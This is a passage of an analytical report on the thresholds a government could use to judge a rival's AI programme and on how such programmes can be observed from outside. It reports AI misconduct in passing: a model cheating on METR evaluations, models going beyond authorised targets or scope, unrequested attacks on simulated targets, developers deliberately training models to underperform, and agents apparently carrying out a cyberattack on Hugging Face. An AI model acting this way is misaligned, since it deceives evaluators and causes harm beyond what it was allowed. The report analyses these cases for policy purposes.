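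Analysts can also compare scores obtained under different test conditions. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, many reports set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside the 7.8 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so much of the apparent leap came from the change of harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown how large this effect could be. An intelligence officer who made the same mistake about a Chinese model might report a sudden breakthrough.

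Even a perfect score would not have established AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels, which is impressive evidence of efficient learning. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

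A measure without a maximum score might stay useful for longer. One example is the task-completion time horizon, measured by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times human experts on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to half. In simplified form, the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* is how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer.

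The best models now exceed the reliable range of this measure too. METR (2026) expanded its task set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take an expert eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. When METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours.

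GPT-5.6 Sol was difficult to measure for a different reason, because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. The trade publication R&D World reports that the model's estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discarded them. METR said that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, and it did not consider any of the figures robust.

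A threshold of 40 hours, for example, would fall between these estimates. METR could not tell whether Sol was above or below it, even with access to the model's private reasoning, and a foreign government would normally know much less than METR did.

Time horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR noted in January 2026 that one of its earlier follow-up studies had found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. Two months later, METR estimated that correcting errors in the task lengths could reduce the best models' horizons by anything from nothing to 60 per cent. These measures are good evidence that AI is improving quickly, which is what METR designed them to show, but they are much less suited to identifying precisely when a country becomes dangerous.

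Test scores would also be easy to manipulate. A developer that wanted to look harmless could test its model with a poor harness, train it to do badly, or publish nothing. One that wanted to look powerful could train its model on questions similar to those in the test. Stanford HAI (2026), an institute that surveys the AI field each year, reports that tests meant to stay difficult for years now reach their limits within months. A government that relied on such tests would have to keep replacing its threshold, perhaps during a crisis.

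### Training compute and the size of clusters

Lawmakers have already set thresholds for AI, mostly based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. These thresholds determine which developers must notify regulators, publish safety plans or report accidents. A company included by mistake has to do some extra paperwork, so many false alarms are acceptable.

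A compute threshold gives early warning, because a country needs chips, buildings and electricity long before it has a dangerous model. MIRI recommends moving red lines back to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because these are easier for others to monitor than a model's abilities. The size of a cluster is also difficult to fake, since a large data centre would be expensive to build even if it were filled with slow chips.

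Training compute is harder to observe than the cluster. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, each able to perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses 40 per cent of that capacity on average. The cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so a training run on the whole cluster would pass the European figure in about three days and the Californian one in about 29. Outsiders who knew the building well might still not know whether the country had spent those 29 days training one large model, training many small ones or answering customers' questions.

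A fixed compute threshold would also go out of date as algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for language models to reach a given level of performance had been halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. A government could lower its threshold to keep up, but each reduction would cover more ordinary commercial models. Training compute also excludes improvements made after training and the compute a system uses when it runs.

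MIRI's proposed compute limit suits MIRI's goal better than the one in this debate. If every large training run is unacceptable, whoever does it, it does not matter that the limit also covers ordinary businesses. A government that wants to stop only its rival, while its own companies build bigger clusters, needs a criterion that separates dangerous programmes from ordinary ones, and compute does not separate them.

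### Automated AI research

Automated AI research is more closely tied to the danger, because it might quickly widen a small lead. MAIM's proponents cite a large fleet of AIs doing fully automated research as an example of a red line. It is hard to tell when a programme has reached that point because automation arrives gradually.

The American companies have begun to publish measures of how much of their development work AI does. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself*, in June 2026, that its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to rate this work.

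OpenAI uses a different standard. In September, it said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Its "intern" and Anthropic's 26 per cent cannot be compared directly, and both companies have commercial reasons to report progress.

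The share of work that AI does is also a poor guide to how much faster the work gets done. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was producing more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *k* times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, the work as a whole gets done 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*) times as fast.

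If AI did its share of the work instantly, automating 26 per cent of research would make it only 1.35 times faster, and automating 80 per cent would make it five times faster. The tenfold speed that worries the proponents of MAIM would require automating 90 per cent. Speed would then rise steeply, to twentyfold at 95 per cent and a hundredfold at 99 per cent. A programme could therefore look manageable for a long time and become alarming after a few last improvements, which an outsider would have trouble distinguishing from the earlier ones.

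MIRI makes a similar objection about timing, calling a response to working automated researchers "as late in the game as one could possibly react". A state could also make progress in such small steps that no single step seemed to justify a response. Setting the threshold earlier, at the abilities that make automation possible, does not help much, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers also have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it after training.

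Harmless programmes would constantly approach a threshold based on full self-improvement. The Decoder reports that Anthropic distinguishes three possible futures: progress stalls; people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more; or AI systems improve themselves without people. Anthropic places itself on the second path. A rival would need to know whether a laboratory was on that path or had moved to full self-improvement, although both could use the same chips and much of the same code.

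### Named dangerous capabilities

A government could base its threshold on a specific ability it fears instead of on general intelligence. AI companies already use such thresholds to decide which precautions a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes a "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Under the April 2025 version, a model reached this level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026.

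A threshold based on the ability to break into well-defended systems would track the danger more closely than an AGI score, because that ability matters to a rival whether or not the model can also recognise music. It would leave little time for a response, though, because a state doesn't need to build factories before launching a cyberattack.

No government has to interpret "Critical" as OpenAI does, and the underlying tests give conflicting measures of Astra's capability. The programmer Simon Willison, who collected the scores, notes that Astra scored 100 per cent on a security test called ExploitBench, where Sol had scored 78.5 per cent, but only 42.4 per cent on another called ExploitGym. Astra would exceed a threshold of 50 per cent on one test but not on the other.

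A company chooses such a level to decide how to store a model, whom to let use it and what to monitor, and it may set the level low as a precaution. If other governments treated an announcement that a model had reached the level as grounds for war, companies would have a reason to stop making such announcements. The public would then lose one of its few sources of information about these systems.

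Capability thresholds also leave out what a system or its owner is likely to do. Burnell and colleagues treat these propensities as something to test separately. The evidence on Astra's propensities is mixed. OpenAI says that in its own test, which gave models a difficult or impossible task, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. In British government tests that The Next Web reported in September, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra carried out unrequested attacks on simulated outside targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for Sol. A government would struggle to tell even whether the newer model was more obedient from these results, which are not evidence of American policy towards China.

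A better criterion would be a threat to the government's second-strike forces, such as sensors that could find all its submarines and mobile launchers. Like the 200 Soviet bombs in *NSC 68*, this criterion is set by identifying a harm and then the means that could cause it. An AGI that only wrote reports would not meet it, but a specialised system that could find submarines would, even if it was nowhere near AGI.

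A criterion based on a rival's ability to prevent retaliation would give more warning than an AGI test if the threat depended on equipment, because the rival would have to build sensors or interceptors and deploy them in large numbers before it could rely on them. An attack on command networks would give far less warning, since a rival could keep it secret until it was used. False alarms are likely, because navies track each other's submarines and governments build missile defences for reasons unrelated to a planned first strike. The criterion would need to distinguish an improvement in these forces from the ability to prevent retaliation almost completely.

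### Conduct

A rival's conduct could also be a criterion, since it may show what the rival intends to do, while the criteria so far concern only what it has. A state that moved its best researchers to a military site, seized control of private companies' chips and refused every inspection would look more threatening than one selling chatbots, even if their models were equally good.

In the MAIM paper, Hendrycks and colleagues expect a government crash programme to alarm rivals. In their scenario, the United States uses emergency powers to direct AI chips to a desert compound, with the declared goal of building superintelligence. Satellites could easily find the compound, and China would be unlikely to wait for the result. They also think that rumours of fortified data centres alone could suggest to rivals that a state was preparing to take the risk.

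But cautious behaviour can look the same. The paper also advises governments to put large data centres in remote places, so that an attack would not endanger cities, and to protect model weights from theft. A country that followed this advice would have guarded facilities far from its towns and strict limits on what its scientists could say, which a rival might mistake for a secret military project. If officials kept security weak to prevent this misunderstanding, terrorists could steal the model more easily.

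Refusing inspections is weak evidence unless they were offered on fair terms. American and Chinese companies have commercial secrets to protect, and neither country would open its best laboratories to the other's officials without getting something in return. Expelling inspectors after both governments had agreed to inspections would be much stronger evidence. This criterion would therefore be more useful if the two governments reached an agreement long before a crisis.

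A large mobilisation is hard to hide, although a state can exaggerate one to gain prestige or bargaining power. A small project inside an existing company might not change the state's conduct. Conduct is therefore most informative when it changes suddenly and the government gives no believable explanation.

### Combining the criteria

No single criterion passes all five tests, so a government might require several together. Suppose it watches for a very large computing cluster, highly automated research and sudden secrecy. Assume that a dangerous programme has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each criterion, that a harmless one has a 30 per cent chance, and that the three criteria are independent.

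If the government requires all three criteria to be met, 73 per cent of dangerous programmes and fewer than 3 per cent of harmless ones would cross the threshold. If it requires only one, those figures would rise to 99.9 per cent and 66 per cent. The stricter rule suits a response that would be terrible to make by mistake, and the looser one suits a response that would do little harm.

In practice, the criteria are correlated. A successful AI company is likely to have a large cluster, use AI in its own research and guard its methods, even if it only wants to sell software. If the same 30 per cent of harmless programmes met all three criteria, requiring all three would produce as many false alarms as requiring just one. Adding a criterion that ordinary companies do not meet, such as testing the system against another country's nuclear command network, would reduce false alarms more than adding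 another sign of commercial success.

Requiring several criteria also delays action, because the government must wait until the rival has met the last of them, which may be the hardest to detect.

| Candidate | Tracks the danger | Outsiders can observe it | Early enough to act | Harmless programmes seldom meet it | Hard to hide or fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by definition or test score | Loosely | Mainly for released models | Uncertain | No | No |
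| Training compute or cluster size | Weakly | Cluster yes, training run hardly | Yes, often years early | No | Cluster yes, its use no |
| Automated AI research | Closely | Hardly | Barely | Only near full automation | No |
| Critical cyber level | Partly | Mainly for released models | Barely | No | No |
| Threat to second-strike forces | Very closely | Partly | Yes for equipment, no for cyberattacks | Only if the bar is very high | Partly |
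| Suspicious conduct | Partly, through intent | Often | Often | No | Large mobilisation yes, small project no |
| Several criteria together | Better than most single ones | Only as well as the least visible part | Later than its parts | Better, unless the parts overlap | Better |

### The same criteria applied to the United States

A rule for when to attack a rival's AI is easier to judge if one imagines the rival applying it. Suppose a Chinese official in late 2026 checks American systems against an American list of criteria.

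By some definitions, the official could record that the United States already has AGI. Forrester says that AGI has arrived, and so does Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, though Forrester complains that Huang never defined the term. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the release announcement, calls the model the most intelligent in the world and gives the 99.9 per cent score. The official could also consult ARC Prize's more careful interpretation, but somebody arguing for an attack would have plenty of American statements to quote.

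American companies have already passed the compute thresholds. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, above the European threshold, and Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, is about five times the Californian one. If 10²⁶ FLOP had been the threshold for an attack, China would already have had its justification.

A threshold based on automated research would depend on the exact percentage chosen. By Anthropic's own measure, a threshold of a quarter was crossed in August 2026. The official might notice that the figure had been below 1 per cent six months earlier and fear that waiting was dangerous. Amdahl's law suggests a calmer interpretation, because the parts of research that aren't automated limit the overall speed-up. So does OpenAI's admission that people still set its research priorities. But both arguments require the official to believe what American companies publish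 about themselves.

OpenAI has said that its model Astra reached the company's own Critical level for cyber capability, and Axios reported that a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. An American would see that restriction as a safety measure, but a Chinese official could also take it to mean that the United States was keeping its best cyberweapon for selected users. A rule that permitted an attack on any rival with such a model would have permitted one on the United States in September.

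The official would find it harder to show that American AI threatens China's nuclear forces. The United States hunts submarines and is expanding its missile defences, and Beijing might suspect that AI is improving both. But neither the test scores nor the companies' announcements show that the United States could destroy nearly all of China's weapons before China could respond. Of the important criteria, this is the one American systems most clearly fail to meet on the public evidence.

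A Chinese official could also point to American conduct. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created, has recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. American AI companies keep their most important methods secret, and even outside evaluation has limits. METR disclosed that its report on Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR. This is a normal commercial arrangement, but the official might wonder what OpenAI's staff removed.

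Washington would surely reject the conclusion that China could attack. It could say that private companies built these systems, mostly to sell them, and that the United States had no plan to use them against China. China could say much the same about its own companies, and Stokes thinks many of them do mainly want to build useful products. If Washington replied that its intentions were better, its criterion would depend on which country has the technology. Governments may actually decide this way, as Fuhrmann and Kreps found for nuclear programmes, but Beijing has no reason to accept that criterion.

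American officials also know firsthand what happened when their own country passed these thresholds. A model with a near-perfect test score and a Critical cyber rating did not give the United States control over China within weeks, so a Chinese model with the same results would be weak evidence that China was about to dominate the United States. This could change if a later system produced a much larger advantage, but officials should then look for that advantage directly.

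A secret American threshold that applied only to China might be useful even if it were unfair. But Chinese officials could write an equally one-sided rule, and American systems would probably meet its conditions first.

### What each criterion could justify

How confident a government needs to be depends on what it intends to do. In the inequality *p* × *s* × *B* > *C*, talks and closer observation have a very low *C*, so they can be worthwhile even when the danger is unlikely, whereas an attack on a nuclear power has an enormous *C*.

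A large new cluster, or a laboratory's sudden halt to publication, would justify looking more closely and asking questions. Evidence that AI was leading most of a rival's research would justify urgent talks about inspections or a slower pace, preferably well before AI's share reached 90 per cent. A model at the Critical cyber level would justify repairing the flaws it might exploit and isolating nuclear command systems. None of these responses would be disastrous if the suspicion were wrong.

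An AGI score could help officials choose which systems to examine, but it should not be the sole basis for any decision. The definition of AGI is disputed, the score depends on the test conditions, and the most dangerous ability might appear below the threshold score. Compute is a worse basis for an attack, because most leading AI companies would count as military threats.

The case for force would be strongest if the government had strong evidence that the rival could soon disable nearly all of the government's nuclear weapons, and evidence that the rival was preparing to do so. The government would also have to believe that an attack could prevent the strike rather than provoke it. This would be pre-emption in the ordinary sense, and the grounds for it would be the same if the rival had developed its sensors and weapons without AGI.

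## What can be observed of a rival's AI programme

An outside government can learn a good deal about the chips, buildings and power lines an AI programme starts with, because they are hard to hide. It can learn much less about the resulting model, whose weights may fit on one hard drive. It would have to learn about the model to find out whether the rival had AGI or could threaten the government's own nuclear forces.

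### Chips

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so analysts can estimate a country's supply from what those companies produce and sell. China buys some of its chips abroad and makes others itself. Epoch AI estimates Chinese production from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component that leading AI chips need in large amounts.

Epoch expects that in 2028 Nvidia, the American market leader, will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei, the main Chinese maker, and will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. If it also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would produce about 11 per cent as much. This estimate gives outsiders a useful ceiling on Huawei's output even though they do not know how much memory it smuggles.

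This is only a ceiling on Huawei's production, and China has other sources of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028. Legal exports are easy to count, but Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs, so import figures miss a growing part of the total. Neither production nor import figures include chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

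### Data centres and electricity

A national estimate does not show where the chips are, or whether one laboratory has enough of them for a large training run. Satellite images can help. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate the size of a data centre, mostly from public sources. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and electrical substation.

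Cooling is the most informative because the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which has to leave the building. The researchers identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure the fans. They use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the units remove, and so how much power the computing equipment uses. They divide this by the power needed per chip to get the number of chips. If they do not know which chips the site contains, they assume the owner installed the chips it was buying about three months earlier.

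At a Google site in Omaha, for example, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Product specifications suggest that the model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. But where the researchers had another figure for comparison, their estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of it, and they believe that 80 per cent of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because they had adjusted the model using the same figures.

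Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Epoch has applied the method to a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts and its capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, this is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

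If the power estimate is correct to within a factor of 1.4 and Epoch has identified the chips correctly, Horinger's true capacity is between about 58,000 and 113,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, the site could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 13 to 25 days, so even at the low end of the capacity range it could train a large model within a month.

Knowing whether a rival has other AI data centres is harder than observing a known one. Epoch estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent, and most of the sites in it are American. China had 633 hyperscale and large data centres in 2023, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), and an analyst would have to work out which of them now contain AI chips. Some data centres have no obvious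 cooling equipment outside, including a standard Amazon design that can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction but poor for finding unknown sites or tracking what happens inside finished ones. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so observing construction can still give long warning. Images can also expose exaggerated claims of progress. In April 2025 the company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

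Beijing can learn more from public sources about American AI data centres than Washington can about Chinese ones. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of the power used by each building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Permits and company statements are harder to obtain in many other countries. Intelligence agencies have better satellites than Epoch can hire, but their images don't show what is inside a building either.

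### From computing power to capability

Even a precise estimate of a data centre's capacity does not show how the site is used. Epoch AI notes that companies may experiment on models, train them and run them for customers in the same data centre. Outsiders also often do not know who is renting the chips, or how many they rent.

A developer can also divide a training run among several sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across multiple data centres. China claims to have gone much further. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a network, activated in December 2025, that connects computing centres in 40 cities and is supposedly 98 per cent as efficient as a single site. Introl sells data-centre services, and no one has independently confirmed the figure. But if dividing a run reduces efficiency only modestly, a government that watches the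 largest sites could miss a large training run.

Algorithms add more uncertainty, because researchers disagree about how fast they improve. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that range, a programme would get between 1.8 and 5.3 times as much from the same compute after a year.

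The estimates published in 2025 vary even more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the gain was about 4 times a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, accounted for a gain of 6,930 times between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.2 times a year. Most of that gain appeared only in large models. For small models they found a total gain of less than 100 times, or at most 1.5 times a year. Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, suggested that the gain might be as high as 60 times a year for a programme trying to match an ability others already have.

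A government might know a rival's computing power exactly but be unsure whether algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 or 4 each year. After two years, the same chips could be about 2 to 16 times as effective as before. This uncertainty is much larger than the factor of 1.4 in Epoch's power estimates. At Scher's rate, an estimate based on chips would be almost useless within a year.

Computing power limits what a programme can do with a breakthrough. A laboratory that trained an AI system that excels at AI research using few chips would need a great many more to run thousands of copies of it. If China has far fewer chips than the United States, it could still make a surprise breakthrough but would have more trouble exploiting it quickly.

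### Spending, staff and published research

Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish accounts, which give some idea of what they can afford. Z.ai, a Beijing developer that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government body that tests AI models. Ministries and private companies need not publish accounts.

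Outside estimates of spending may also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. Epoch puts Horinger's cost at $6.4 billion, which it calculates by multiplying a satellite-based estimate of the site's power by a standard price of $38 billion per gigawatt. An analyst who treated the cost as a second piece of evidence would be counting the power estimate twice.

Job advertisements and lists of authors show who works where and on what. A sudden stop in publication can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, correctly inferred that the Americans were keeping their research secret, and wrote to Stalin urging work on a Soviet bomb. A similar stop in AI is weaker evidence, because companies often stop publishing to protect their profits.

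### Released models and the measured lag

Many of China's best models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. CAISI can therefore run them on its own servers and choose its own tests, which gives the American government its most direct public evidence of Chinese capability.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks, two of which were not public, and compared it with leading American models. It used a method from school examinations that gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)). Fitting these numbers to all the results at once puts models that took different tests on a common scale. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, which means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

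On CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked only two months behind. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because it committed to its tests before seeing the results. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, and found a smaller gap.

| Chinese model | Ability tested | Comparable American model | Approximate lag |
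|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

The gap can also look larger on particular tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, tested whether the Chinese model Kimi K3 could exploit 41 software flaws. K3 never became able to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the American models, although it finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

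These comparisons cover only the models that companies have released. Suppose a Chinese laboratory finished a model five months before releasing it, and the model was eight months behind the best public American one when it was released. It would have been only three months behind when it was finished. If American laboratories held their models back for just as long, the gap between finished models would still be eight months. CAISI's tests cannot show how long either side waited, and a military programme that released nothing would not appear in the results.

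The lag is still some evidence about secret work. A secret programme would compete with DeepSeek and Z.ai for scarce chips and talented people, so a very large one would probably slow them down or draw away staff whose absence others would notice. A small group with a better algorithm might do neither.

### Models that laboratories have not released

Public information about AI programmes can be incomplete even in the United States, as OpenAI's unreleased models show. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A foreign analyst who tested only released models would have judged OpenAI by GPT-6 Astra instead.

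On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from an unreleased model that had already produced a much-discussed claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Many of the manuscripts included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so outsiders could confirm some of the model's abilities without access to it. The proofs did not show how much computing power the work had taken, or whether the model would be equally good at designing missiles.

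Outsiders learned about this work because OpenAI published it, and about GPT-6.1 Astra because the press reported on it. A Chinese laboratory could keep a similar model secret, and Chinese newspapers would have less freedom to report on it. CAISI was able to test Claude Mythos Preview with its outer safeguards switched off, but for the Chinese models in the same comparison it used weights that anyone could download.

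Chinese analysts cannot download the leading American models, which are closed. They have to use them through the companies' servers, where the companies can restrict and monitor their use. In a September report, Anthropic described operations linked to China that had used its Claude models.

### Intercepted communications and human sources

To learn about an unreleased model, a government would probably have to intercept messages, break into the laboratory's network or recruit someone who works there. In 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters and monitored its executives' communications. A similar operation against an AI laboratory might yield test results, or even the model's weights, which would let the government run its own tests. The laboratory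 could make this much harder by moving its most sensitive work to an isolated network.

Messages are also hard to interpret. As MIRI points out, espionage may tell a government what foreign developers think of their model, but the developers may be mistaken.

People inside a programme can reveal details that satellites cannot detect. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about Huawei's AI systems and DeepSeek's own computing equipment and training methods. His remarks were unusually specific, but he could have been mistaken or trying to impress his audience, so the newsletter checks them against technical papers and supply-chain data.

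American laboratories are targets as well. Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*, describes the arrest in October of a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse the engineer of hiding a recording device in an office where staff held confidential meetings. If this unproven accusation is true, one employee could have learned about plans and products that outsiders could not have inferred from the company's data centres.

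Human sources take a long time to recruit and may know only part of a project. A government that started recruiting them only after it noticed a suspicious data centre would probably be too late.

### Why AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and usually releases radioactive material. The treaty organisation that monitors nuclear testing has a worldwide network, planned at 321 stations, that detects tremors and sound waves and samples the air. More than 20 seismic stations recorded North Korea's first test in October 2006, even though its yield was under a kiloton. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon from the test. The tremor showed when and where the explosion had happened, and the gas helped to confirm that it was nuclear.

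AI chips use about the same amount of electricity whether a training run succeeds or fails, so even a perfect measurement of a site's heat would not reveal a breakthrough. The researchers themselves may not recognise one until they have tested the model for weeks.

The difference between observing nuclear and AI programmes is smaller when a country builds bombs without testing them. South Africa made six nuclear weapons without a confirmed test and admitted it only in 1993, after dismantling them. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans that looked like a nuclear explosion, but experts still disagree about what caused it. Outsiders have to infer the existence of an unreleased AI model from other evidence, as they do with an untested bomb, but the model's developers can test it thoroughly without outsiders noticing.

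Outsiders might notice an AI system when somebody uses it, or when it escapes control. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed a cyberattack against it. OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. Other governments would learn from such an attack that somebody had capable AI, but might not be able to tell whose it was.

### How governments track foreign AI

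The AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025 recommends that US agencies monitor foreign frontier AI projects, as IAPS notes. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, names the Department of Energy, CAISI and the National Security Council among the bodies involved in assessing what such projects mean for national security.

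CAISI's evaluations are the most visible result. CAISI has tested a series of Chinese models, so officials can follow changes over time. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models performed worse and cost more than American ones. By the spring of 2026 DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the force had 120 days to advise the president on the technology's risks and opportunities and how the government could respond. This mandate is much broader than watching China, although Clayton told CNBC that America needed to stay ahead of its adversaries. As director, he can see secret intelligence that CAISI's public reports do not include.

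Other governments know less than Washington does. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) found that European institutions had limited awareness of progress in frontier AI, and proposes building permanent capacity to follow it. Without that capacity, European governments would have to rely heavily on Washington's account of how close China was to AGI, even when Washington was asking for their support against China.

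The proposals for better tracking mostly concern inputs. MIRI, for example, would watch chip factories and large clusters. CNAS also wants to track performance thresholds, which would require access to the models or reliable information about them. The Federation of American Scientists recommends checking satellite images against permits, photographs and other public records. Inspections could reveal more if both governments agreed to them.

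Washington could also test its methods on American laboratories. Analysts with no inside access could estimate the abilities of an unreleased American model, using only the kinds of evidence they could get about a Chinese one, and officials could then compare the estimate with the laboratory's own test results. Epoch has done something similar with cooling equipment, checking its estimates against permits. If the analysts could not judge the American model accurately, officials would have little reason to trust their estimates of Chinese models.

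## How intelligence estimates of a breakthrough go wrong

Analysts can have good evidence about a rival's programme and still misread it. In 1949 American intelligence agencies failed to foresee a foreign weapons breakthrough that was weeks away, and in the late 1950s and in 2002 they reported foreign weapons that did not exist. Missing a breakthrough may deprive a government of its chance to act, and reporting one that has not happened could lead it to start a needless war.

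### The Soviet bomb of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces this forecast to October 1946, when the agency expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Further analysis moved the date towards the end of that range, so the forecasts became "more precise but less accurate". According to Burr (2009), the CIA repeated the 1953 date three weeks after the test because its analysts did not yet know about it.

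The analysts had based their timetable on the American project. In 1947 they thought the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had built in December 1942, and concluded that a bomb was at least three years away. But the Soviets already knew a bomb would work, and they had German scientists working for them and spies inside the American project. The CIA did not believe the spying had helped, but Burr thinks it saved the Soviets a year or two.

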